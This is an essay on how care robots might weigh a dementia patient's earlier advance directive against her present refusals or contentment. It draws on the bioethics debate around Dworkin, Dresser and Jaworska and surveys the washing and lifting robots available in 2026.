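# Earlier and present wishes in the ethical reasoning of care robots

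## What happens when a person's earlier and present wishes about care conflict?

Adults can plan for a time when illness has taken away their ability to make decisions. They sign instructions, talk with relatives and doctors, or live for decades in a way that makes their wishes fairly clear to the people around them. But a person with dementia often still has definite likes and dislikes, and what she wants now may conflict with what she asked for earlier. Bioethicists have argued since the 1980s over which wish should govern. Engineers who design care robots face the same question, because a machine that washes or feeds people needs some rule for when a person turns away from it.

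In an invented case, Ruth writes at 68, while in good health, that if she ever needs care, she wants her carers to wash her every day, even if she later objects. At 81 she has moderate dementia and lives in a care home. One morning a washing robot reaches for her shoulder, and she pushes its arm away. In a second version, Ruth does not resist. She has gone several days without a wash and sits contentedly by the window.

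Whoever or whatever carries out the earlier wish must overcome a person who is resisting in the first version, but need only disturb a person who is comfortable in the second. Washing is less serious than the decisions about resuscitation and tube feeding that fill much of the writing on advance planning, but it happens every morning, so a rule that gets Ruth's wash slightly wrong will do so several hundred times a year.

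### Dementia and the capacity to decide

Dementia is a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms that can be caused by several diseases, most commonly Alzheimer's. In *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, the ethicist Mario Kropf (2025) lists reduced memory, worsening physical condition, psychiatric abnormalities and trouble with everyday life among its features. About 55 million people have dementia, and according to estimates he cites, that number will more than double by 2050. It usually advances over years. Early on, a person forgets names and recent events and loses track of complicated tasks, but she can hold a conversation and manage most of her day. Ruth is at the moderate stage, when a person needs help with dressing and washing and may fail to recognise people she knows. Late in the illness, a person depends on others for nearly everything and may have little speech left.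 Kropf adds that a person's desires may change as the illness advances. It is often hard for others to tell whether a new desire reflects a value change, meaning a change in what Ruth cares about, or a passing effect of confusion, pain or a bad night.

Whether Ruth may decide for herself depends on her decision-making capacity, not on her diagnosis alone. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Ruth may be unable to follow a discussion about selling her house but still able to choose between a shower and a flannel wash. She may be able to make a decision in the morning that she cannot make in the evening or during an infection. Her capacity also depends on the help she gets. Bennett, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *Assistive technologies for people with dementia*, raise the possibility that devices which support memory,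 or which break a complex decision into smaller ones, could extend how long a person makes her own decisions about health care.

If Ruth has the capacity to decide about washing this morning, her refusal settles the matter, because she wrote her statement for a time when she could not decide. The conflict is hard only if she lacks that capacity, so the example must also assume that someone competent to assess her has found that she cannot weigh the decision. In a real care home, staff seldom stop for a formal assessment before each wash, and a robot would probably have to rely on a recorded finding that might be weeks old.

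### Kinds of earlier wish

Ruth's statement is an advance directive, a statement made while she had capacity about the care she wants or does not want once she has lost it. Because she added that the washing should go on even if she later objects, it is also a self-binding directive. This is also called a Ulysses contract, after the captain who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Advance care planning is the wider practice of ongoing conversations in which a person records values and wishes for later care. It does not always lead to a formal directive.

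Many people leave something less definite. Ruth might have written only a statement of values, such as that she would hate to be dirty in company. That would give her carers a reason to wash her, but they would still have to decide how often, and what to do if she said no. Or she might have agreed with her daughter that the daughter would make sure she was kept clean. Her daughter could remember what Ruth meant and might feel bound by the agreement, and the two of them could have changed its terms while both were able to.

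The loosest kind of earlier wish is an inference from past conduct. Ruth showered every morning for fifty years, so presumably she would want a shower now. But perhaps she showered because she worked in a kitchen, and what she chose to do for herself is weak evidence of what she would have wanted a stranger, or a machine, to do to her. Relatives often make this inference. Kropf defends their role by appealing to a relational view of autonomy, in which a person's decisions are bound up with her ties to other people. He argues that family and close friends know the preferences, dislikes and beliefs that shaped her, and can draw on them when she no longer can. He adds that those values often matter to the relatives themselves. But this could also make their inferences less reliable, since a daughter who cares a great deal about cleanliness may be quick to see the same concern in her mother.

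The directive differs from Ruth's other earlier wishes because in it she considered that she might one day object, and said what should happen if she did. Storing each wish in a robot as the same entry, "daily wash", would be simple but would lose this difference.

### Kinds of present signal

Ruth's refusals at 81 also take different forms. She might give a reason, such as that the water was cold yesterday and her hip hurts. Giving a reason does not prove that she has capacity, and many people with full capacity refuse things without giving one, but the carer at least learns what to change. The carer learns much less from bodily resistance, such as the push in the first version. Ruth may be refusing the wash, the robot or this hour of the day, or she may be in pain or not have understood what the arm was. A patient carer finds out by changing one thing at a time and trying again. A bare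 "no" falls somewhere between a reasoned refusal and a push, and all three are present refusals.

Institutions have handled such conflicts poorly. Bennett and colleagues note that the traditional response to "concerning behaviour" by people with a cognitive impairment has been physical restraint or medication. Staff who respond this way treat the resistance as a symptom to control and stop asking why the person is resisting.

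Contentment differs from refusal because Ruth, in the second version, has not declined a wash. Her ease suggests that being unwashed does not trouble her, but not that she would mind being washed. The obvious way to find out is to offer. If she accepts, the conflict disappears, and if she refuses, her case becomes the first version. The second version isolates the question of whether anyone wrongs Ruth by leaving her unwashed while she is content, when she had earlier asked them not to.

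Precedent autonomy is a person's claimed right to decide, while she still can, how she will be cared for after she loses that ability. If this right exists, Ruth at 68 has authority over how carers treat her at 81. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the right by appealing to a person's interest in how her life goes as a whole.

### What an ethical reasoner does

An ethical reasoner is the part of a robot's software that compares possible actions by moral criteria. It is separate from the software that moves the arm and from fixed safety limits such as a maximum force. When Ruth pushes, the robot might carry on, stop and wait, offer a warm flannel, come back in an hour or call a member of staff. The reasoner estimates how well each action meets the criteria that the designers chose, which might include protecting her skin, sparing her distress and doing what she wants. It then selects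 an action by some rule for combining those estimates. Its inputs are sensor readings of her voice and movements, and a preference profile, which is the stored record of her wishes that the robot uses to choose its behaviour. In Ruth's case, the profile and the sensors give different values for the single criterion "what she wants", so a designer has to decide beforehand which of them counts, or how much each does.

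### What care robots can do in 2026

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, divides care robots roughly into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift, while socially assistive robots talk, prompt and keep people company. Kropf (December 2025) concluded that robots alone usually cannot dress a person or get her out of bed, and that they are unsuitable for taking over personal hygiene completely. He was writing about socially assistive robots such as Pepper and NAO, which were not built to lift people. His conclusion is therefore true of them almost by design, and it does not establish whether the same limits apply to physically assistive robots.

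The nearest thing to a counterexample on getting out of bed comes from a late November 2026 report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026). It reported that AIREC, a wheeled humanoid from Waseda University and partners in Edinburgh and Abu Dhabi, had moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair in a laboratory with no human help. The mannequin weighed 15 kilograms, and its wrists and knees were loosely fixed to make it easier to handle. The robot's shoulders lack the torque to lift a real person of about 50 kilograms or more. AIREC also performed the lift open-loop, meaning it played back a movement learned in simulation without correcting for what it met on the way. A robot working like that cannot respond to a person who stiffens or pushes.

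RIBA-II, a Japanese robot designed for moving patients, lifted a patient in a demonstration as early as 2011, according to 凤凰网. AIREC's developers want one machine that can do many jobs. The Star's *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) lists helping a person sit up or put on socks among its abilities, along with cooking scrambled eggs and doing laundry. In a nursing facility, however, the developers tried out exercise support and conversation, according to the *Progress Report* from JST, Japan's science and technology agency. Dressing is also still a research topic, and *Wearing A Coat* (2026) studies it using two robot arms and a simulation of the garment.

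Demonstrations also make the robots look more capable than they are. Giulia De Togni, who studies Japanese care robots at the University of Edinburgh, described in Asia Times (2026) a Tokyo laboratory where engineers had repeated a mannequin lift hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. In many of the tests she watched, staff had cleared the floor and adjusted the lighting, and in some cases a person was partly or wholly controlling the robot remotely.

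For washing, the answer depends on the type of robot. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues, 2026) states that current systems lack the safety and reliability for complex, sustained physical contact with people. The researchers recorded three clinicians, in gloves fitted with pressure sensors, washing six able-bodied volunteers aged 22 to 31, and then had a soft robotic hand repeat the strokes on a mannequin. The recordings leave out the chest and pelvis, which the ethics board did not allow them to include. *PrioriTouch* (2025) went further and used a robot arm to wipe ground coffee, standing in for dirt, off the arms and legs of eight people. None had a visible mobility limitation, and they told the robot aloud when its touch was uncomfortable.

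Machines that wash people without a robotic arm are already in daily use. 聯合新聞網's *全自動洗浴機 造福臥床長輩* describes a washing cabin at a hospital in Tainan, Taiwan. One trained aide slides the patient in from a special trolley, and fine jets of water wash the patient in a little over ten minutes. The older method took three or four staff at least an hour. A Japanese manufacturer planned to ship a similar "human washing machine" to care facilities from March 2026, according to The Star's *Human washing machine showcased at Osaka Expo to go on sale* (2025). Chen, in *Robôs cuidadores*, a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes devices in Chinese care homes that detect waste, then clean and air-dry bedridden residents. 韩 (2026), in *智能机器人进入如厕照护现场 杭州养老机构试水“有尊严的照护”*, reports a trial of toileting robots in Hangzhou. Developers at a showcase in Seoul had separate devices for bathing, excretion,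 feeding and transfer, according to The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026).

These are single-purpose machines, and some hardly count as robots under the definition that Leineweber and colleagues adopt, a movable machine that performs tasks automatically or with some autonomy. Claims about more general machines deserve caution. ZuoWei Technology's launch announcement, *ZUOWEI Unveils Humanoid Care Robots to Address Global Aging Challenges* (2026), presents two humanoids that supposedly help with bathing, toileting and feeding, but it offers no test results. According to HK01's *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁 專家：距離實用仍遠*, a humanoid called D1 delivered objects on spoken request in a Tokyo care home but failed, over several attempts, to pour water from a jug.

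Kropf's statement therefore holds for dressing and getting out of bed, apart from a laboratory test with a light mannequin. It needs qualifying for hygiene, because machines already do much of the cleaning once a person has put the resident in place.

### Which parts of the problem exist now

People with dementia already refuse care they once asked for, and human carers decide every day what to do about it. A washing cabin does not change who decides. In Tainan, the aide would have to choose whether to wheel an unwilling Ruth towards it.

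Robots that prompt people are also in use, at least in pilot projects. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot in a New Hampshire apartment that reminds a man with dementia to eat lunch and drink water, and asks him to answer yes or no to an exercise session. If a person asks for such reminders while she has capacity and answers "no" to them after losing it, the robot has to respond to a small version of Ruth's conflict. The stakes are low because the robot can do little more than ask.

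The robot in Ruth's room does not exist yet. It would have to approach her and wash her without a carer, recognise her push as a refusal, look up what she wrote at 68 and decide which of the two to follow. Some software does take a user's preferences into account while a robot gives physical care. The system in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) enforces safety limits strictly and satisfies preferences where it can, but a typical preference there is that the robot should not block the view of the television. Researchers have tested robotic washing on mannequins and on healthy volunteers who could say when something was wrong, so the tests leave out most of what makes Ruth's case difficult.

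The hand that Lakshmipathy and colleagues built gives an idea of how far care robots are from recognising a refusal. When it only replayed the clinicians' strokes, it often lost contact with the mannequin or pressed too hard, so they added a correction. The hand now moves towards the body until the pressure on its sensors matches what the clinician applied, and backs off if the pressure goes higher. This rule is sensible for a mannequin, which can't pull away. But if Ruth drew her arm away, the pressure would drop and the hand would follow her.

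## Why should an earlier wish govern someone who no longer holds it?

Dworkin's best-known defence of precedent autonomy, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), uses the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik, a medical student, had written about. As Sergeant (2024) retells the case in *The problem of value change*, Margo listened to the same songs repeatedly and could not remember her carers' names. But she enjoyed reading and painting, and Firlik thought her "one of the happiest people" he had ever known. Dworkin asks readers to suppose that Margo, years before she fell ill, had signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needs treatment for a curable illness.

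Dworkin concludes that doctors who followed the directive would respect Margo's autonomy and also do what was best for her. His critic Jaworska points out in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* that these are two arguments, and either could succeed if the other failed.

### The argument from autonomy

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, begins by asking why anyone should respect a choice that looks bad for the person making it. A common answer is that people usually know their own interests best. He calls this the evidentiary view, and on this view directives would have little force, because people are poor judges of what would suit them in circumstances they have never met. But he thinks the view is mistaken even about healthy adults. We let people smoke who wish they didn't, and we let a patient give up treatment so that someone else can have it, though neither claims to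 be acting in their own interest. Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view, that autonomy matters because it lets each person shape a life by her own character and convictions. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Respect for autonomy protects a person's capacity to shape her life by her own convictions, whether or not her choices are good for her.
2. A period of dementia is part of the same life, so a decision about how others should treat her then is a decision about her own life.
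3. While she had that capacity, she made an actual decision about the circumstances she is now in, and she did not change her mind while she still could.
4. She has since lost the capacity, so her present desires cannot cancel the decision.
5. Respect for her autonomy therefore requires others to follow the decision, even against what she now wants.

The second premise assumes that one person survives from health into dementia, and Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions would fall if she did not. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Dworkin defends it with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is of sound mind when he begs, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood. But suppose the accident that made him need blood has also deranged him, and doctors know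 that he will recover his reason and be appalled at what they did. Dworkin believes that giving him the transfusion would then violate his autonomy, even though he is asking for it, because his derangement has taken away his power to revoke the document.

One reply is that the man's later horror explains our reaction. Dworkin answers with another variation, in which the man is of sound mind, begs for blood, and will certainly regret it tomorrow. Dworkin holds that doctors should still give it to him, so predicted regret cannot decide the matter. This shows that regret alone is not enough to override a plea, but it could still matter when the man is also deranged, and Margo and Ruth, unlike him, will not recover and be appalled. Dworkin would say that regret matters only because it confirms that the man never changed his mind while competent. He may be right, but the example still supports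 his conclusion about dementia less firmly than he suggests.

The fourth premise is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because Dworkin means the general ability to see decisions as part of a whole life organised around convictions, not the capacity to make a single decision. He says that a person with mild dementia keeps her right to autonomy if her choices are fairly stable and continuous with her earlier character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* confirms that he kept this threshold in *Life's Dominion*. So a finding that Ruth cannot weigh this morning's decision about washing would not be enough, on Dworkin's account, to give authority to what she wrote at 68. Someone would also have to establish that she can no longer direct her life by any convictions, which is often unclear at the moderate stage. Others reject the premise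 outright. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Dementia*, for example, treats both past and present wishes as expressions of a person's autonomy.

Dworkin admits that his conclusion is austere, since it could mean letting someone die who pleads to live. But it concerns only autonomy. Carers might be unable to refuse such a plea, or have other good reasons to grant it, and Dworkin asks them to acknowledge that they would be overriding the person's autonomy. Ruth's carers could accept his whole argument and still decide not to wash her by force.

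### The argument from best interests

Dworkin's second argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels from moment to moment, such as enjoying a meal or not being bored. Critical interests concern whether one's life as a whole goes well by one's own convictions. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, gives a casual game of golf as an example of an experiential interest. Dworkin holds that someone who doesn't share such a pleasure isn't making a mistake or living a worse life. But a parent who cares about her child's success has an interest in the success itself, not just in the pleasure of hearing about it.

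1. People have critical interests as well as experiential ones.
2. Critical interests generally matter more to how well a person's life goes.
3. Others can serve or damage a critical interest when the person no longer feels or remembers it.
4. Someone with serious dementia cannot form new critical interests, so her earlier ones are still hers.
5. Following her earlier convictions can therefore be best for her, even if it makes her present experience worse.

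In support of the third premise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sailor who cared about his beautiful wooden boat. After he dies, it makes sense for others to look after the boat for his sake. It would make no sense to give an old woman dolls because she enjoyed them at six, if she no longer gets anything from them. The contrast seems right, but preserving the boat can't make the sailor's experiences worse, because he is dead. Ruth is alive and may be frightened. The boat example therefore shows that an interest can survive after the person stops feeling it, but not how much distress it would justify. That depends on the second premise, where "generally matter more" is too vague to settle whether a moderate interest in being clean outweighs acute fear every morning. Jaworska disputes the fourth premise, since she thinks many people with dementia can still form critical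 interests.

A robot's designers would need to store the inputs to the two arguments separately. The argument from autonomy requires a record of what Ruth decided, when, whether she had capacity, which circumstances she had in mind and whether she revoked the decision. The decision either covers this morning or it doesn't. The argument from best interests requires an estimate of what she cared about and how deeply, which the robot could revise as evidence came in and weigh against her comfort.

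Ruth's fifty years of morning showers could inform the estimate, but they are not a decision about her later care. Dworkin says that precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision, and that a choice others find consistent with the person's old habits is not enough. He thinks the right does not apply to the great majority of people with dementia, because they made no such decision.

Legal writing often treats substituted judgment (deciding as the person would have if she still had capacity) as a way of respecting her autonomy, even where she left no instructions. Dworkin counts such reconstructions only as evidence about her best interests. A designer who followed the legal usage could give a guess based on Ruth's showers the same standing in the robot's profile as her signed directive.

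### How a lapsed wish could still have authority

The legal scholar Nancy Rhoden reached a conclusion close to Dworkin's in *The Limits of Legal Objectivity* (1990). She was responding to Rebecca Dresser, who would base decisions on the patient's current interests. According to Rorty's course notes, *Reading SAL Week 7*, Rhoden objected that Dresser's position would let surgeons operate on a Christian Scientist as soon as he became incapable, even if he had written his refusal the day before. The example is a good argument against ignoring directives altogether. It is less relevant to Margo or Ruth, because a man who has just lost consciousness has formed no new wish that opposes the old one.

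Rhoden's deeper claim is that a moral agent is more than her present self, because who she is now depends partly on the future she plans for. Sergeant takes from Rhoden the idea that a person's identity includes her history and relationships as well as her memories. Rhoden also pointed out that directives can express concern for other people. In one of her examples, a woman with a terminal illness that pregnancy makes worse refuses an abortion because she wants to leave a child behind. She writes this down and then loses capacity. It would be odd to describe her directive as a prediction of what she will later enjoy.

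For Rhoden, a directive is a choice, and it would fail if treated only as evidence of the patient's preferences. If Ruth's document is evidence of what she wants at 81, her push against the robot's arm is better and more recent evidence and outweighs the document, but if the document is a choice, the push does not change the fact that she made it. Rhoden nonetheless accepted that duties to other people or the irrationality of the choice can override the duty to honour a directive, and that less formal statements of preference have a weaker claim.

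In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock also defend directives, but part of their defence is closer to the evidentiary view. Sergeant quotes them as saying that letting people decide for themselves is "instrumentally valuable in promoting a person's well-being". To that extent, a directive's authority depends on how well the person who wrote it foresaw the situation it covers. *Beyond competence* (Jongsma and van de Vathorst, 2015), which defends directives for dementia research, cites Buchanan and Brock for the point that false or insufficient information weakens a directive's authority. Ruth at 68 knew what a shower felt like, but she probably did not know how it would feel when a machine she could not recognise reached for her shoulder.

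Buchanan and Brock set another limit for cases in which illness changes someone so much that a different individual now exists. If the new individual is still a person, they hold that nobody else, including her predecessor, may run her affairs. If she is no longer a person, her predecessor has "something like a property right" over what happens to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this extension of property to a conscious being controversial. The right would also be of little use for a woman at Ruth's stage, because someone who can complain that yesterday's water was cold is presumably still a person.

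Neither Rhoden nor Buchanan and Brock fully explain how others can respect a preference that nobody now has. One answer is that Ruth never gave up her preference. Jongsma and van de Vathorst argue that losing the ability to reaffirm a preference is different from renouncing it, and they note that a person's marriage and mortgage remain valid after she develops dementia. The comparison is imperfect because a spouse and a bank have relied on those commitments, while perhaps no one has relied on Ruth's promise to be washed.

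John K. Davis argues in *Precedent Autonomy and Subsequent Consent* (2004) that people can respect a wish long after someone held it, just as they can celebrate an event long after it happened. To explain why an old wish should prevail over a new one, he says that people sometimes have a further preference about which of two conflicting preferences others should satisfy. He calls this a resolution preference, and says that respecting a person's autonomy means following it. Someone losing competence may have had her resolution preference years ago, while someone gaining competence, such as a child, may form it only later. In *Precedent Autonomy, Surviving Interests, and Advance Medical Decisionmaking* Davis makes a similar point about a person's most inclusive preference, the one she preferred to satisfy over its competitors. For a competent adult this is nearly always her latest, but for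 someone in decline it may be an earlier one.

Ruth's directive fits Davis's theory unusually well because, by adding "even if I later object", she said which of two wishes should win. Margo's imaginary directive, as Dworkin describes it, contains no such clause, and most real wishes about daily care don't either. The theory also suggests that carers should find out whether Ruth still wants her earlier wish to win. A push is no sign that she has compared the two wishes. But if they remind her of what she wrote and she replies, "I know, but I've changed my mind about that," she may have a new resolution preference, although her carers would have to judge whether she understood what she was setting aside.

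### From life support to washing

The directives in Dworkin's essay concern life-prolonging treatment or what should happen to a person's property. His argument is weaker when applied to washing. Others can follow a directive like Margo's by refraining from doing something, but following Ruth's means handling her body. Ruth also has to live through the result of her instruction each time she is washed, whereas a refusal of life support usually takes effect once.

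A critical interest in cleanliness also seems to depend on how Ruth lives over time, so missing one wash barely affects whether she lived, on the whole, as a clean and dignified person. A wash that frightens her, however, is fully unpleasant while it lasts. Her carers could often protect most of the critical interest by waiting until the afternoon or offering a flannel, and by making sure she was clean before visitors came. The argument from autonomy leaves less room for this, because she specified a daily wash.

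Ordinary care, such as providing food, can involve convictions as serious as those about medical treatment. The Alzheimer's Society's *Making sure your diet and choices are respected as you get older* describes how a man called John visited his father, who had dementia, in hospital and found him eating ham sandwiches. The father had been a vegetarian for more than thirty years and had forgotten. John's mother, also a vegetarian, then told him, "Please don't ever let me eat meat." She later developed dementia too. On Dworkin's view, only the mother made the kind of decision that precedent autonomy protects. The father may have had an equally deep critical interest, but his carers could appeal to it only as part of what was best for him.

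A harder case arose in Sweden, where a man named Oscar was receiving vegan meals in a unit for severe dementia, in line with his past habits and his wife's wishes. *Shifting identities*, published by V for Life, a charity that campaigns for older vegans and vegetarians, reports that staff gave him meatballs by mistake. He loved them, noticed that the other residents had been eating different food, and refused vegetables from then on. His wife said the illness had distorted him. The staff were divided, but eventually served him meatballs. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza told the charity's panel that a directive would most likely have changed the decision. He also suggested that Alzheimer's disease can impair moral reasoning and may bring cravings for foods such as meat, which would make Oscar's new taste poor evidence that he had reconsidered his ethics. Lavazza's article on the case, *Of Meatballs,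 Autonomy, and Human Dignity* (2018), treats human dignity as the main consideration and says that respecting it may require different things at different stages of the illness.

Ben Davies, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, is more inclined to enforce an earlier diet than an earlier refusal of life-saving care, because a vegan meal usually does the person no harm. He accepts that this reason no longer applies if someone will eat only the food she once abhorred, which is roughly the situation Oscar ended up in. He adds that carers seldom learn that a vegetarian's tastes have changed unless they change her diet, and they usually have no good reason to do that. This is a problem for a robot that learns preferences by offering choices, because offering Ruth sausages to update her profile might create a conflict that the robot would then have to resolve.

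Davies also wonders whether moral commitments have a stronger claim than personal ideals. He believes eating meat would still be wrong even if he stopped thinking so, whereas someone who loves philosophy need not think a life without it is a moral failure. He is unsure, and suspects he may just be favouring his own values. But the suggestion helps with Ruth, because her wish to be clean looks more like a personal ideal than a duty to anyone else.

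A practical way to identify a critical interest is to ask whether Ruth at 68 would have thought her later life worse without something, even if she never missed it. Suppose she left several other pieces of evidence of her wishes besides the directive.

| What Ruth did or said | Did she decide about later care? | What it probably expresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote that carers should wash her daily, even if she objects | Yes | A critical interest, if being clean was part of her self-respect |
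| Showered every morning for fifty years | No | A habit, perhaps from working in a kitchen |
| Gave up meat at thirty because she thought killing animals wrong | No | A critical interest |
| Always wore dark dresses with pockets | No | A habit, or an interest in comfort |
| Told her daughter she never wanted to eat lunch with strangers | Perhaps | An experiential interest, if she simply found small talk tiring |

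If Ruth now enjoys lunch with the other residents, her old dislike of small talk is no reason to seat her alone. Her carers can also replace a dress that is hard to put on, unless dressing in a certain way meant more to her than they know. Her avoidance of meat is different, because her reason for it did not depend on taste.

The directive about washing is the hardest to classify because it records what Ruth wanted but not why. Bae, in an undergraduate essay that otherwise sides with Dworkin, proposes reading a directive as a conditional and checking whether its condition holds. Her version of Margo refuses treatment because she expects dementia to take away her self-awareness and her ability to plan, a reason that came from an essay prompt, not from Dworkin. If Margo turned out to still have both, Bae would have the doctors treat her, and they would still be following Margo's own values.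 If Ruth wanted daily washing because she dreaded smelling bad in front of visitors, her condition would not be met on a quiet day without any, and carers could leave her by the window. But if she thought going unwashed would be a kind of defeat even if nobody noticed, the directive would still apply when she was content at the window.

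## Why might the present person's wishes or contentment prevail?

Ruth's carers deal with her as she is at 81. Because she can no longer decide for herself, there must be some other reason for her directive about washing to give way to what she wants or enjoys now. Critics of precedent autonomy have offered several reasons, and they don't all support treating her the same way.

### Present welfare

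Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argued that when people with dementia can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard a directive meant to hasten death. Rutenkroger, in *Navigating dementia and delirium*, describes Dresser as appealing to Margo's current experiential interests, while Dworkin lets critical interests prevail. Without treatment, Margo would lose her days of reading and painting and gain nothing she could recognise as a benefit.

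Present welfare differs from present wishes, because people sometimes want things that harm them. If Ruth went unwashed for so long that her skin broke down, Dresser's argument would support washing her, whether or not she had a directive, and a carer who gave up every time she pushed them away would be neglecting her. Her push matters to her welfare as a sign of fear, pain or dislike. On most mornings that would be reason enough to stop, since one missed wash does little harm.

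People who plan ahead may also misjudge what dementia will be like. Dresser, quoted by Newswise, says surveys in the United States show dementia starting to rival cancer as the most feared disease. Yet *That was just your life* (Vulliermet and Kenis, 2024) cites research by Hertogh and colleagues in which people recently diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease tended to adapt, and then postponed or cancelled earlier directives. If a few months' experience can change someone's mind about dementia, a directive written by a healthy person at 68 is a doubtful forecast. But the people in that research were at an early stage and could still revise their own plans. The finding is therefore a good reason to review directives soon after diagnosis, but weaker evidence about how life feels at Ruth's stage.

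A plan can work against a person's later welfare even when she has made no factual mistake. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, imagines Rupina, who writes that she should not receive treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Rupina knows that the disease progresses slowly and that following her directive might shorten her life considerably. Hawkins uses such cases to question whether past desires are relevant to a person's well-being at all. If they aren't, Dworkin's argument from best interests fails, although his argument from autonomy could still succeed.

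The best reply is that treatment would be good for the patient now but might make her life as a whole worse. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagined an intellectually proud, creative woman who signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she has dementia. As *Ethics of care challenge to advance directives for dementia patients* (2022) describes the case, she later forgets the directive, catches pneumonia and says she wants to live. McMahan would give priority to the earlier part of her life, because it is by far the larger part and a long decline might reduce its value. In *Eudaimonia and well-being*, Byers (2020) disputes the idea that dementia can retroactively spoil what someone had valued before it. She also rejects the common assumption that life after the onset of dementia is worth relatively little. McMahan's reply has some force when years of life are at stake, but very little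 in Ruth's case, since nobody would think worse of her first 68 years because she missed some washes at 81.

### Personal identity

Dresser also used an argument that would leave the directive with no authority at all. It relies on Derek Parfit, a philosopher who explained a person's survival over time by psychological links such as memories, intentions and traits of character. According to Rutenkroger, she claims that a new Margo emerges with dementia, and that this new Margo is the one who catches pneumonia. Applied to Ruth, the argument runs as follows:

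1. The woman of 81 is the same person as the woman of 68 only if enough psychological links connect them.
2. Dementia has destroyed most of those links.
3. So the woman in the care home is not the person who wrote the directive.
4. People may make advance decisions about their own care, but not about anyone else's.
5. So the directive has no more authority over the woman in the care home than a stranger's instructions would.

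The first two premises are hard to satisfy together. Parfit distinguished direct links between two times from continuity, which needs only a chain of overlapping links. Ruth may remember almost nothing of being 68, but if she remembers that yesterday's water was cold, she is linked to yesterday, and the woman of yesterday was linked to the day before. The chain may hold until dementia is severe. Parfit also thought direct links matter and come in degrees, so a defender of the argument could make the weaker claim that a directive gradually loses authority as those links fade. But that would give carers no point at which to stop following the directive.

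Allen Buchanan examined the problem in a 1988 article, before he and Brock wrote *Deciding for Others*. He argued that surviving as the same person should not require a very high degree of psychological continuity, because promises, contracts and responsibility for past acts all require treating someone as the same person through large psychological changes. If the required degree is low, only very severe brain damage will end a person's existence, and damage that severe will probably leave no person at all. There would then rarely be a second person whose rights the advance directive violates.

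Dworkin also holds that identity survives dementia. Few people would accept that the woman of 81 is somebody new, since she would then have no daughter, and the savings that pay for her room would belong to someone who no longer exists. Vulliermet and Kenis add the case of Mrs G., who was mute and did not interact with her husband until an anti-dementia drug greatly improved her condition. They conclude that a self that seems lost may only be dormant. A follower of Parfit could agree and say that the psychological links were there all along, but the case still gives reason not to conclude from a patient's silence that those links are broken.

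Intuitions about identity also seem unstable. Walsh reports experiments by Earp and colleagues in which people were most inclined to call a patient with dementia a different person when the story mentioned no directive. Muramoto (2011), in *Socially and temporally extended end-of-life decision-making process for dementia patients*, thinks it is a mistake to choose between a former self and a current self. He argues that as the illness advances, the people and surroundings that support a patient become part of her mind. He proposes that the patient, her family and her clinicians decide together, step by step, over the years of the disease.

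Even if the identity objection succeeded, it would only cancel Ruth's directive. Carers would still have to decide whether to go ahead with the wash by considering her welfare and her present wishes.

### The capacity to value

Jaworska's disagreement with Dworkin is more damaging because she accepts much of his framework. She argues that people with dementia can still form critical interests and retain the capacity for autonomy. If Jaworska is right about Ruth, Dworkin's reasons for respecting what Ruth wrote at 68 are also reasons for respecting what Ruth cares about at 81.

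Dworkin thinks autonomy requires a grasp of one's life as a whole, but Jaworska thinks a person can value things without one. In her account, someone who values a thing, and doesn't merely want it, believes it would be a mistake to stop caring about it and tends to judge herself by whether she lives up to it. By contrast, someone who wants a biscuit doesn't think it would be a mistake to lose her appetite. A person who can't remember last year could still value things in this sense.

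Jaworska's best-known example is a patient who, as Sergeant retells the case, did not know what day it was, retained nothing new and got lost on the way to the bathroom. She still wanted to volunteer as a research subject because she believed she should "help her fellow man". Her reason was about other people rather than how taking part would feel, so it would be strange to call this an experiential interest. She also did not need to remember much of her life to hold that belief.

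The test requires less than decision-making capacity does. Sergeant points out that capacity also depends on verbal fluency and working memory, so a person may care about something but be unable to keep the options in mind long enough to choose between them. Other people then have to work out which option fits what she cares about. The volunteer, for example, might need someone else to judge whether a particular study was safe.

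Karin Jongsma and her colleagues doubt that people with dementia can value things in the sense needed to override a directive. They distinguish preferences, which rest on values a person has developed and adjusted over time, from wishes, which come and go. They think a person with dementia has wishes but is unlikely to form new preferences about her care. Sergeant replies with Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing, which requires someone to believe a thing is valuable, treat it as a reason for acting and have emotions towards it that she thinks fitting, none of which takes years of reflection. He also cites Smebye and colleagues, who describe people with diminished abilities clarifying their values in conversation with caregivers.

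Sergeant adds that even Margo values things in this sense, because she regularly pursues what she enjoys. That seems too generous, as people also regularly pursue ordinary pleasures. Unlike the research volunteer, Margo is not described as giving a reason.

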